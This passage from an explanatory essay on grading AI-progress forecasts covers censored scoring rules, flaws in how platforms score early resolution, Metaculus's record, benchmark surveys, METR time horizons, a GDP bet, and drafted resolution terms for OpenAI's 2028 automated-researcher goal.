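After five years without the milestone, Ana has lost 1 bit and Ben has lost 0.25. In the constant-chance model, the loss from waiting is simply the time divided by the median, so each further year costs Ana 0.2 bits and Ben 0.05. Ben gains 0.15 bits on her every year. When the milestone arrives, Ana gets 2 bits back, because she had always thought it four times as likely as Ben did to arrive at the next moment. In year 6, her lead is therefore:

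2 − (6 × 0.15) = 1.1 bits

Ben would have won if the milestone had taken longer than 2 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 13 years. The score counts the time that has already passed without the event and doesn't depend on what happens next, so his lead in year 5 is not an example of early-grading bias.

Similarly, the censored CRPS is the sum of the squared probabilities up to the cut-off, so after five years Ana scores 0.49 and Ben scores 0.04.

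A grader should use a *proper* score for censored data, meaning one that forecasters can't expect to improve by stating something other than what they believe. Some plausible scores fail this test. Jonkers and colleagues note that other researchers proposed a version of the CRPS for censored data in 2020, and that a 2022 paper showed it isn't always proper. Yanagisawa (2023), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis*, extended four standard scores to censored data and proved that they are proper under certain conditions. But to compute some of these scores, the grader needs to know how likely the event was at each time, which is what the forecasters are trying to estimate. If the grader takes these probabilities from the forecast itself, a bad forecast distorts the standard it is judged by. In simulations by Jonkers and colleagues, scores of this type sometimes ranked a wrong forecast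 above the true one.

Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues (2022), in *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?*, found another problem with a Brier score that medical researchers commonly use. If the study ends before everyone has had the event, the score favors forecasts that expect events too soon, especially at late dates. For AI milestones, this would favor people who predict them too early. The censored log score can also become improper in theory, but it ranked forecasts reliably in their simulations. They recommend testing on at least 50 to 100 cases, far more than most AI milestone forecasters will provide.

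Even a proper score can't measure the part of a forecast beyond the cut-off. Two forecasters who agree about the next five years but disagree completely about the following 50 will have identical scores in year 5.

These methods also assume that the cut-off is unrelated to when the event happens. That is reasonable if a grader always publishes on 31 December, but less so if someone decides to grade old forecasts because AI has just passed a famous test, since the early success then determines the cut-off.

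### Error in years and error as a ratio

People often judge a forecast by how far its date was from the event. They can measure the distance in years or as a ratio, and the two measures sometimes disagree about who was closer. Suppose again that a milestone takes six years:

| Forecast | Error in years | Error as a ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 4 years too early | Too early by a factor of 3 |
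| 12 years | 6 years too late | Too late by a factor of 2 |

If an event takes six years, a two-year forecast is closer than a 12-year forecast in years but further off as a ratio. Measuring in years tends to favor forecasters who expect things soon, because a forecast of this event can be at most six years too early but any number of years too late.

The choice also changes how bad some of the misses in earlier sections look. Simon and Newell missed their ten-year deadline for chess by about 29 years, and Amodei missed his six-month deadline for code by eight to 12 months. In years, Simon and Newell's miss was roughly 30 to 40 times as large as Amodei's. As a ratio, it was less than twice as large:

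Simon and Newell: 39 ÷ 10 = 3.9  
Amodei: 14 ÷ 6 ≈ 2.3, or 18 ÷ 6 = 3

Error in years matters more to someone who has to plan around a date. A ratio is a better measure of whether the forecaster understood the pace of progress, because missing by a year is a serious mistake in a six-month forecast and a very good result in a 40-year one. But a ratio depends on when the forecaster made the prediction. If someone predicts in 2020, and again in 2028, that an event will happen in 2030, and it happens in 2034, both forecasts are four years too early. The ratio of the actual wait to the predicted wait is 14 ÷ 10 = 1.4 for the first forecast and 6 ÷ 2 = 3 for the second.

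The same choice affects the CRPS, which weights every year equally on an ordinary scale and every doubling of time equally on a logarithmic one. Dillon notes that Metaculus allowed both kinds of scale and that he didn't separate them in his analysis. The log score ranks forecasters in the same order on either scale, because changing the scale multiplies all their densities at the event by the same number.

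### How platforms score questions that resolve early

Forecasting sites usually average each person's score over time because people can update their forecasts. That average depends on what the site does if a question resolves before its scheduled end.

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, showed that the method used by Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, could reward people for exaggerating. The site averaged Brier scores only up to the date when the question resolved. In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening after two weeks. Otherwise the question stays open for the rest of the year and resolves "no". A forecaster who says p for two weeks and 0% afterwards can expect a score of:

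0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2 ÷ 52) × p²

If the event happens, those two weeks make up the forecaster's whole score. If it doesn't, they are only two of the 52 weeks scored, so a high forecast in those weeks barely hurts the score. A forecaster who believes the probability is 10% therefore gets the best expected score by forecasting 74%.

The site can fix this by always dividing by the question's full scheduled length. Both outcomes then give the two weeks the same weight, and the best answer is 10%. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it knew about the flaw and had raised it during the IARPA tournament, but that other participants had voted against correcting it. Its private platform for superforecasters used a proper scoring rule.

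Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that the site uses the full scheduled length. If someone lands on the Moon early, a question about a landing before 2030 resolves at once, and forecasters get a score of zero for each remaining day. On the site's main scale, zero is what a 50% forecast earns and higher is better. Someone who averages +60 for two years on a ten-year question that then resolves "yes" gets:

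60 × (2 ÷ 10) = +12

The low score surprises users who were right, but without the zeros they could gain by starting near 100% and lowering their forecasts later.

Metaculus uses the log score for questions about dates. If the event hasn't happened by the last date on the scale, Metaculus scores the probability that the forecaster gave to "later than this". The censored log score handles "not yet" the same way.

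Fair scoring may still not produce honest forecasts if people are impatient. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, point out that forecasters get their points sooner when an event happens early, which gives them a reason to overstate its chances. Suppose that an event has a 40% chance of happening, made up of a 20% chance of happening early and a 20% chance of happening late. A forecaster who values early points 50% more than late ones does best, under a Brier score, by saying:

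(0.40 + 0.20 × 0.5) ÷ (1 + 0.20 × 0.5) ≈ 45%

Hoga and Lehmann compared 775 Metaculus questions about events with a fixed date, such as elections, with 798 questions that could come true early. They used only questions whose deadlines had passed, which rules out early-grading bias. When forecasters said 25%, the event happened 23.2% of the time on fixed-date questions but only 17.1% of the time on the others. Differences in topic did not explain the gap, and it remained when they compared each of 202 forecasters' own answers on the two types of question.

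They conclude that impatience is the cause, but people may also overestimate how often things change before a deadline, whatever the rewards. In either case, forecasts about unscheduled events ran too high. Early-grading bias makes forecasts look too low, so the two errors can offset each other and a careless grader could miss them. Only about 3% of the forecasts on questions that could come true early concerned AI, so the size of the effect on AI milestones is uncertain.

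### Metaculus's record on AI questions

Mühlbacher, Scoblic and Aldred measured how well Metaculus forecast the AI questions that had resolved by 2023. The site's Community Prediction is the median of its users' forecasts, weighted toward recent ones. Its Metaculus Prediction also gives more weight to users with better records and makes the result more extreme.

| | 64 yes-or-no questions (Brier score) | 88 questions about dates or quantities (CRPS) |
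|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| A forecast with no information | 0.25 | 0.172 |

To calculate the CRPS, they rescaled each question's range to run from 0 to 1, so these figures aren't in years.

An earlier critic had found a Brier score of 0.237 on a smaller set of questions and called the site's performance "near chance". The larger set gives a better score of 0.207, which is also not bad for hard questions. In a simulation, Mühlbacher and his colleagues found that even a perfectly calibrated Community Prediction would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. They worked for Metaculus, as a commenter pointed out, but Dillon had found a similar score of 0.203 on an earlier set of 41 yes-or-no questions.

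The 2016 survey's Brier score was also about 0.21, but this doesn't mean the researchers and the Metaculus users were equally good. The researchers were forecasting more than five years ahead, while half of Dillon's yes-or-no questions had horizons of 77 days or less. Metaculus users could also update their forecasts as news came in, and the site's averages include forecasts made shortly before a question closed.

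Prieto (*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, 2023) found weaker results for 111 AI questions, 69 of which had resolved by June 2023. The average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all Metaculus questions about dates or quantities, on a version of the log score where higher is better and zero means no information. About 70% of the forecasts scored above zero.

Prieto found no overall bias towards fast or slow progress, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Forecasters had expected too little progress on AI benchmarks, and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Forecasts about two years ahead did no worse than those less than a year ahead. The tournament also included questions with horizons of more than six years, but those were still open in 2023. The scored forecasts therefore cover only months or a few years, and can't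 show how much to trust a Metaculus date for general AI that is a decade away.

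## How to write a forecast that can be graded

A scoring rule is no use until people agree on what happened. If Hinton had said which scans he meant, or Amodei whose code, most of the later arguments about their forecasts would not have arisen. A forecaster who wants a clear verdict can work through eight steps before publishing:

1. Name the task and the threshold. Words such as "reliably" need a number, such as 19 successes in 20, or two graders will set different bars.
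2. Fix the scope, the help allowed, the number of attempts and the cost. A system that succeeds once in a hundred expensive tries, with an expert guiding it, is very different from one that succeeds cheaply and alone at the first try.
3. Choose between feasible, demonstrated and deployed. "Demonstrated" is usually the easiest to grade because it leaves public evidence.
4. Give probabilities for at least three dates. A single date can't show whether the forecaster would have expected a late event to come a year later or never.
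5. Name the resolver and the data source, including the version. Otherwise people will choose between sources after seeing what each one shows.
6. Say what happens if nobody runs the test or the test lapses, so that the forecast doesn't fail for reasons unrelated to AI.
7. Set rules for amendments. A dated correction is much easier to defend than a new interpretation after the result is known.
8. State when and how someone will score the forecast, so that nobody can pick the moment or the formula that suits them.

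### Benchmark questions with a one-year window

Short windows and public benchmarks make many of these steps easier. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, describe a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI. Between November 2024 and January 2025, 421 people forecast the best scores that AI would reach on five benchmarks by 31 December 2025. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results:

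| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (an expert's reference solution scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, security competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

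These questions had clear resolutions because each had a deadline and a numerical answer. But Epoch AI corrected its OSWorld figure from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing, which doubled the median forecaster's error from 6.3 points to 12.6. A forecast should therefore allow time for corrections before the verdict becomes final.

The RE-Bench question shows why the number of attempts matters. Its rules let an AI try each task many times, as long as this cost less than paying human experts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 0.61 by making 128 half-hour attempts at each task and having an automatic scorer pick the best one. That cost about $1,300. Human experts cost about $1,500, and their median score after eight hours was 0.66.

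Suppose that a system has a 2% chance of reaching some threshold on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent:

One attempt: 2%  
Five attempts: 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10%  
128 attempts: 1 − 0.98¹²⁸ ≈ 92%

A question about whether AI "can" reach the threshold could resolve yes or no for the same system, depending only on how many attempts the grader allows.

For SWE-bench Verified, Binksmith and colleagues allowed only one attempt, so they did not count the 71.7% that OpenAI reported for its o3 model, which was the best of five attempts. They reasoned that software engineers don't normally have the hidden tests that show which attempt worked. That rule makes sense for repairing software, but many attempts are reasonable for a problem such as speeding up a program, where anyone can time each version and keep the fastest.

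The RE-Bench result also has a gap. The question asked about the original seven tasks, but the 1.13 comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five. For the average over all seven to match the median forecast of 1.1, the model would have needed this average on the missing two:

(7 × 1.1 − 5 × 1.13) ÷ 2 ≈ 1.03

If the model that scored 1.13 had done worse on the missing tasks, the forecasters would have been slightly too optimistic. But Epoch AI thought newer models might have beaten 1.13 if tested, which would have made the forecasters too pessimistic. Accepting the best available result was reasonable, but the rules should have said how to handle missing tasks.

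Questions that relied on OpenAI's own risk ratings were harder to settle. One asked whether the company would rate a model "High" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks by the end of 2025. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced its rating system, and Binksmith and colleagues announced that the question would resolve as ambiguous. Epoch AI later graded it "Yes", because GPT-5.2 seemed to have met the old standard. A forecaster who had said 30% would get a Brier score of 0.49 if the question resolved "Yes" and no score if it resolved as ambiguous. A question about persuasion got no verdict because OpenAI had dropped the category.

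A forecast should also give the starting value and its date. The survey listed the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI part was from August 2024. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and actual revenue was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI worked out that the true starting value was about $6.4 billion. Tripling that would have given only $19.2 billion, so the old figure explains only a small part of the forecasters' error.

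### When the measure is uncertain

Naming a data source doesn't help much if the source can't distinguish between the possible answers. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest software tasks, by length, at which METR would measure an AI succeeding about half the time by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives her median as 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

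This forecast is well specified, but the measurement turned out to be much less precise. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released soon afterwards, was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. All three of Cotra's figures fall inside that interval. The benchmark had too few very long tasks to measure the model's ability precisely.

The method of analysis matters too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the times for human workers could raise or lower the estimates by a factor of 2.3. For a model at 12 hours:

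12 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 5 hours  
12 × 2.3 ≈ 28 hours

The same model could therefore fall below Cotra's 20th percentile or above the median. The rate of improvement was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A question about how fast task length doubles would be safer than one about whether task length passes 24 hours.

Equal proportional increases in time horizon may not be equally hard to achieve, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. A forecaster who extrapolates from the first tenfold increase could easily set too early a date for the second.

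A forecaster who still wants to use task length should name the version of the benchmark and say whether only METR's central estimate or the whole confidence interval must clear the threshold. METR may still replace the benchmark before the deadline. Its November 2026 update added longer and more open-ended tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

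### A bet with written settlement terms

The economist Benjamin Moll and the philosopher William MacAskill chose a sturdier measure when they bet on whether AI would soon cause explosive economic growth. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms, which they worked out with three other people on the social network X within about two days in August 2026. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15% above the highest quarterly level it had reached a year or more earlier.

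The comparison with a peak stops a recovery from a recession from counting as explosive growth. Suppose that GDP per person falls from 100 to 88 and then rises to 102 within a year:

Growth over the year: 102 ÷ 88 ≈ 1.16, or 16%  
Growth over the previous peak: 102 ÷ 100 = 1.02, or 2%

The bettors also planned for problems with the data. They named one series from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. If a release shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, they will wait for the bureau's third estimate. Later revisions won't reopen a settled bet. The population figure counts only humans, even if official statistics one day include AI systems.

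The weakest term leaves the decision to a neutral arbiter if there is a dispute or the bureau abandons the series. The bettors haven't chosen the arbiter, so they might have to agree on a person when they already disagree about the result. The Kurzweil–Kapor rules are better on this point because they let the Long Now Foundation fill the third committee seat.

The terms also don't require AI to have *caused* the growth. This is probably wise, because economists could argue about the cause for years, and US GDP per person normally grows by about 2% a year, so 15% growth from another source is very unlikely.

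MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000:

60,000 ÷ (60,000 + 240,000) = 20%

A bet at these odds suggests only that one side puts the chance above 20% and the other puts it below, so it doesn't replace a set of stated probabilities. MacAskill's side could win as soon as a qualifying quarter appears, while Moll's side has to wait until early 2034, so any tally of such bets before then will have early-grading bias.

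### How OpenAI met its "research intern" goal

OpenAI's goals for automating its own research have much looser terms. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) reported that the company wanted an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028.

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first goal, an intern, "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition has no success rate, number of attempts or cost limit. It is quite easy to meet if "can" means that the system sometimes succeeds, but much harder if it means that a researcher can hand over several days' work and expect to get it back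 finished.

Much of the evidence concerned how heavily researchers used AI agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day, and the research organization was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that these figures measure how much work people hand over to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. OpenAI also reported that success rates had generally risen, but that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

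Those interventions fit the phrase "under human direction", so OpenAI's verdict is defensible on its own definition. But nobody else could have reached a different verdict. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI used its own data to grade itself on a target it had chosen and defined.

OpenAI published a second *Research acceleration* report in November, with figures much closer to what a grader needs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

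| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents working alone failed at about two-thirds of the tasks that would fill most of a working day, and they presumably did worse on tasks lasting several days. In September, OpenAI had arguably met its goal if an "intern" could have an attentive supervisor, but not if the intern had to work alone for days.

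The rise since March is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If a team gave agents only these two kinds of task, its overall success rate would depend on the mix:

Half monitoring: 0.5 × 79% + 0.5 × 25% = 52%  
Four-fifths monitoring: 0.8 × 79% + 0.2 × 25% ≈ 68%

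The rate would rise by 16 points without any improvement in the agents. A forecast based on these figures would need a fixed set of tasks.

### OpenAI's 2028 goal, rewritten

OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company says the system should work under human supervision and advance both deep learning and alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Harvey described a system that could handle entire research projects autonomously. The draft below reconciles the two descriptions by letting people supervise the system but not help with the research. OpenAI has not endorsed these terms, and the probabilities are invented to represent a forecaster who shares the company's optimism.

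1. **Event.** An OpenAI system completes whole AI research projects about as well as experienced researchers do.
2. **Task.** A panel writes 20 one-page briefs, ten on deep learning and ten on alignment, and keeps them secret until the test. Each brief describes a problem but no method, and would take an experienced researcher about a month. The system chooses a method, runs experiments and reports the results. A researcher from outside OpenAI works separately on the same brief.
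3. **Threshold.** For each brief, three judges compare the two reports and check the code without knowing who produced which. The system passes if most of the judges prefer its work on at least eight of the 20 briefs.
4. **Help, attempts and cost.** People may approve spending and stop unsafe actions, but they may not suggest ideas, fix code or choose between results. The system submits one report per brief. It has the same budget for experiments as the researcher, and running it costs no more than twice the researcher's pay.
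5. **Meaning of "arrived".** The system must demonstrate the ability in the panel's test. It need not be on sale or in ordinary use.
6. **Probabilities.** 30% by 30 September 2027, 60% by 31 March 2028 and 85% by 31 March 2030.
7. **Resolver.** OpenAI appoints one of the five panelists and METR appoints another. Those two choose the other three by 30 April 2027. The panel sees all the evidence. OpenAI may redact the published reports but not the results, and the panel says whether its verdict depends on anything redacted.
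8. **Missing tests.** The panel offers a test before each date in clause 6, and another in March 2029. If OpenAI declines, the system has not passed. If the panel can't offer a test before one of the dates in clause 6, nobody scores that date unless the system has already passed. A pause in AI development does not move the dates.
9. **Amendments.** The panel may clarify the wording before a test if it publishes its reasons. It may not change the threshold or the dates.
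10. **Scoring.** The panel publishes each verdict 90 days after the test, which leaves time for corrections. Once all three dates have passed, it averages their Brier scores.

The threshold of eight allows for bad luck. If the threshold were ten, a system exactly as good as the researchers would fail about 41% of the time. With a threshold of eight, it would fail about 13% of the time. A system whose work the judges preferred only a quarter of the time would pass about 10% of the time.

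Three dates let the grader distinguish a near miss from a bad one. If the system first passes in March 2029, a year after OpenAI's deadline, the average Brier score is 0.16. If it hasn't passed by the end of March 2030, the score is 0.39.

Clause 8 counts a refusal as a failure because OpenAI set the goal and controls the system. The clause about pauses covers a real possibility. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown the same weekend the company announced its intern. A pause might be good policy, but a forecaster who expects one should lower the probabilities instead of extending the deadline later.

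The 90 days for corrections are useful because research results can turn out to be wrong after publication. OpenAI released a set of mathematical results on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

An outside panel is worth the effort because a company's own measures are hard to compare or check. Anthropic counts its model as leading a task if the model completes most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision, and some of the ratings come from the model itself. Staff surveys aren't a good substitute. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report from Anthropic and found that the company's survey of staff AI use provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions.

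METR's later assessment of Anthropic shows the limits of outside access. METR could state its main conclusions freely and say whether they depended on redacted evidence, and clause 7 is based on that arrangement. But readers still couldn't check most of the evidence that mattered. The panel for OpenAI's goal would face the same problem if the reports contained trade secrets.

### What precision costs

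The draft is much easier to grade than "an automated AI researcher by March 2028", but it could still miss an important part of research. Good researchers also choose which problems are worth a month's work, and the panel makes that choice for the system by writing the briefs.

Precise measures often leave out this kind of judgement because it is hard to score. In METR's November tests, AI systems had to design new ways of evaluating AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, although newer models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. A forecast of coding scores alone would not have captured this weakness.

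The gap between a measure and real work can be very large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks with OpenAI's data on real research tasks. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times as long. On that ratio, a system that appeared able to do a 40-hour task would manage only this much real work:

40 ÷ 33 ≈ 1.2 hours

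The ratio is uncertain because it compares different kinds of tasks and relies on extrapolation. Even if it is several times too high, a forecast about benchmark tasks would be a poor guide to when AI could do a week of someone's job.

A developer can also meet the literal terms of a forecast with a narrow trick. Secret briefs make it harder to train a system on the answers, but OpenAI could still train one to write reports that appeal to judges. Checking the code would catch false results, but not unimportant findings presented as exciting. The panel could require other researchers to reproduce the main results, which would catch more mistakes but make the test slower and more expensive.

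Each test in the draft needs 20 months of researchers' time, or up to 80 months for all four, before anyone pays for judges or computing. If most forecasts required this much work, people would make fewer of them, and the remaining forecasters might choose events that are easy to measure instead of events that matter. Moll and MacAskill's bet shows that good terms don't always take long to write, but the two could rely on a government to measure GDP.

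A casual forecaster can use a shorter form with an event, a date, a probability and a judge, such as "I give a 60% chance that by 31 March 2028 METR will say publicly that an OpenAI system can do a month-long research project without help." People could still argue about "can" and "help", and METR might never make a statement, but this is far better than a forecast with no date or judge.

Pairing an easier threshold with a harder one, as Cotra did for 2026, reduces the risk of setting a single threshold in the wrong place. An easier version of the OpenAI forecast could let a supervisor give the system an hour of advice each week. If the system passed with advice and failed without it, that result would be much more informative than a single "no". But both versions use the same briefs and judges, so neither would test whether the system can find good problems. A second test of a different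 kind would help more than another threshold on the same test.

After the test, the panel could also publish a separate verdict on whether the system meets the spirit of the forecast by doing the work people would expect of an AI researcher, and explain any difference from the formal result. This protects against a system passing the test with a narrow trick, but the panelists may expect more of an AI researcher as they get used to better AI. The formal result should therefore decide the score. If the panel could overrule it, the outcome would depend on five people's impressions instead of the forecast's ten clauses.

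### Grading old forecasts without a window

Nobody can add these terms to a forecast from 1957 or 2016, so a grader should instead publish the verdict under each reading a listener could reasonably have had at the time, ideally listing the readings before looking up what happened. The grader can say which reading seems most natural, but should still show the others. For example, the invented 2022 forecast that AI would "soon translate as well as a professional" is wrong if "soon" meant two years, right if it meant three years and the test is the WMT rankings for English to German, and still not right in December 2026 if a professional must handle awkward sentences reliably.
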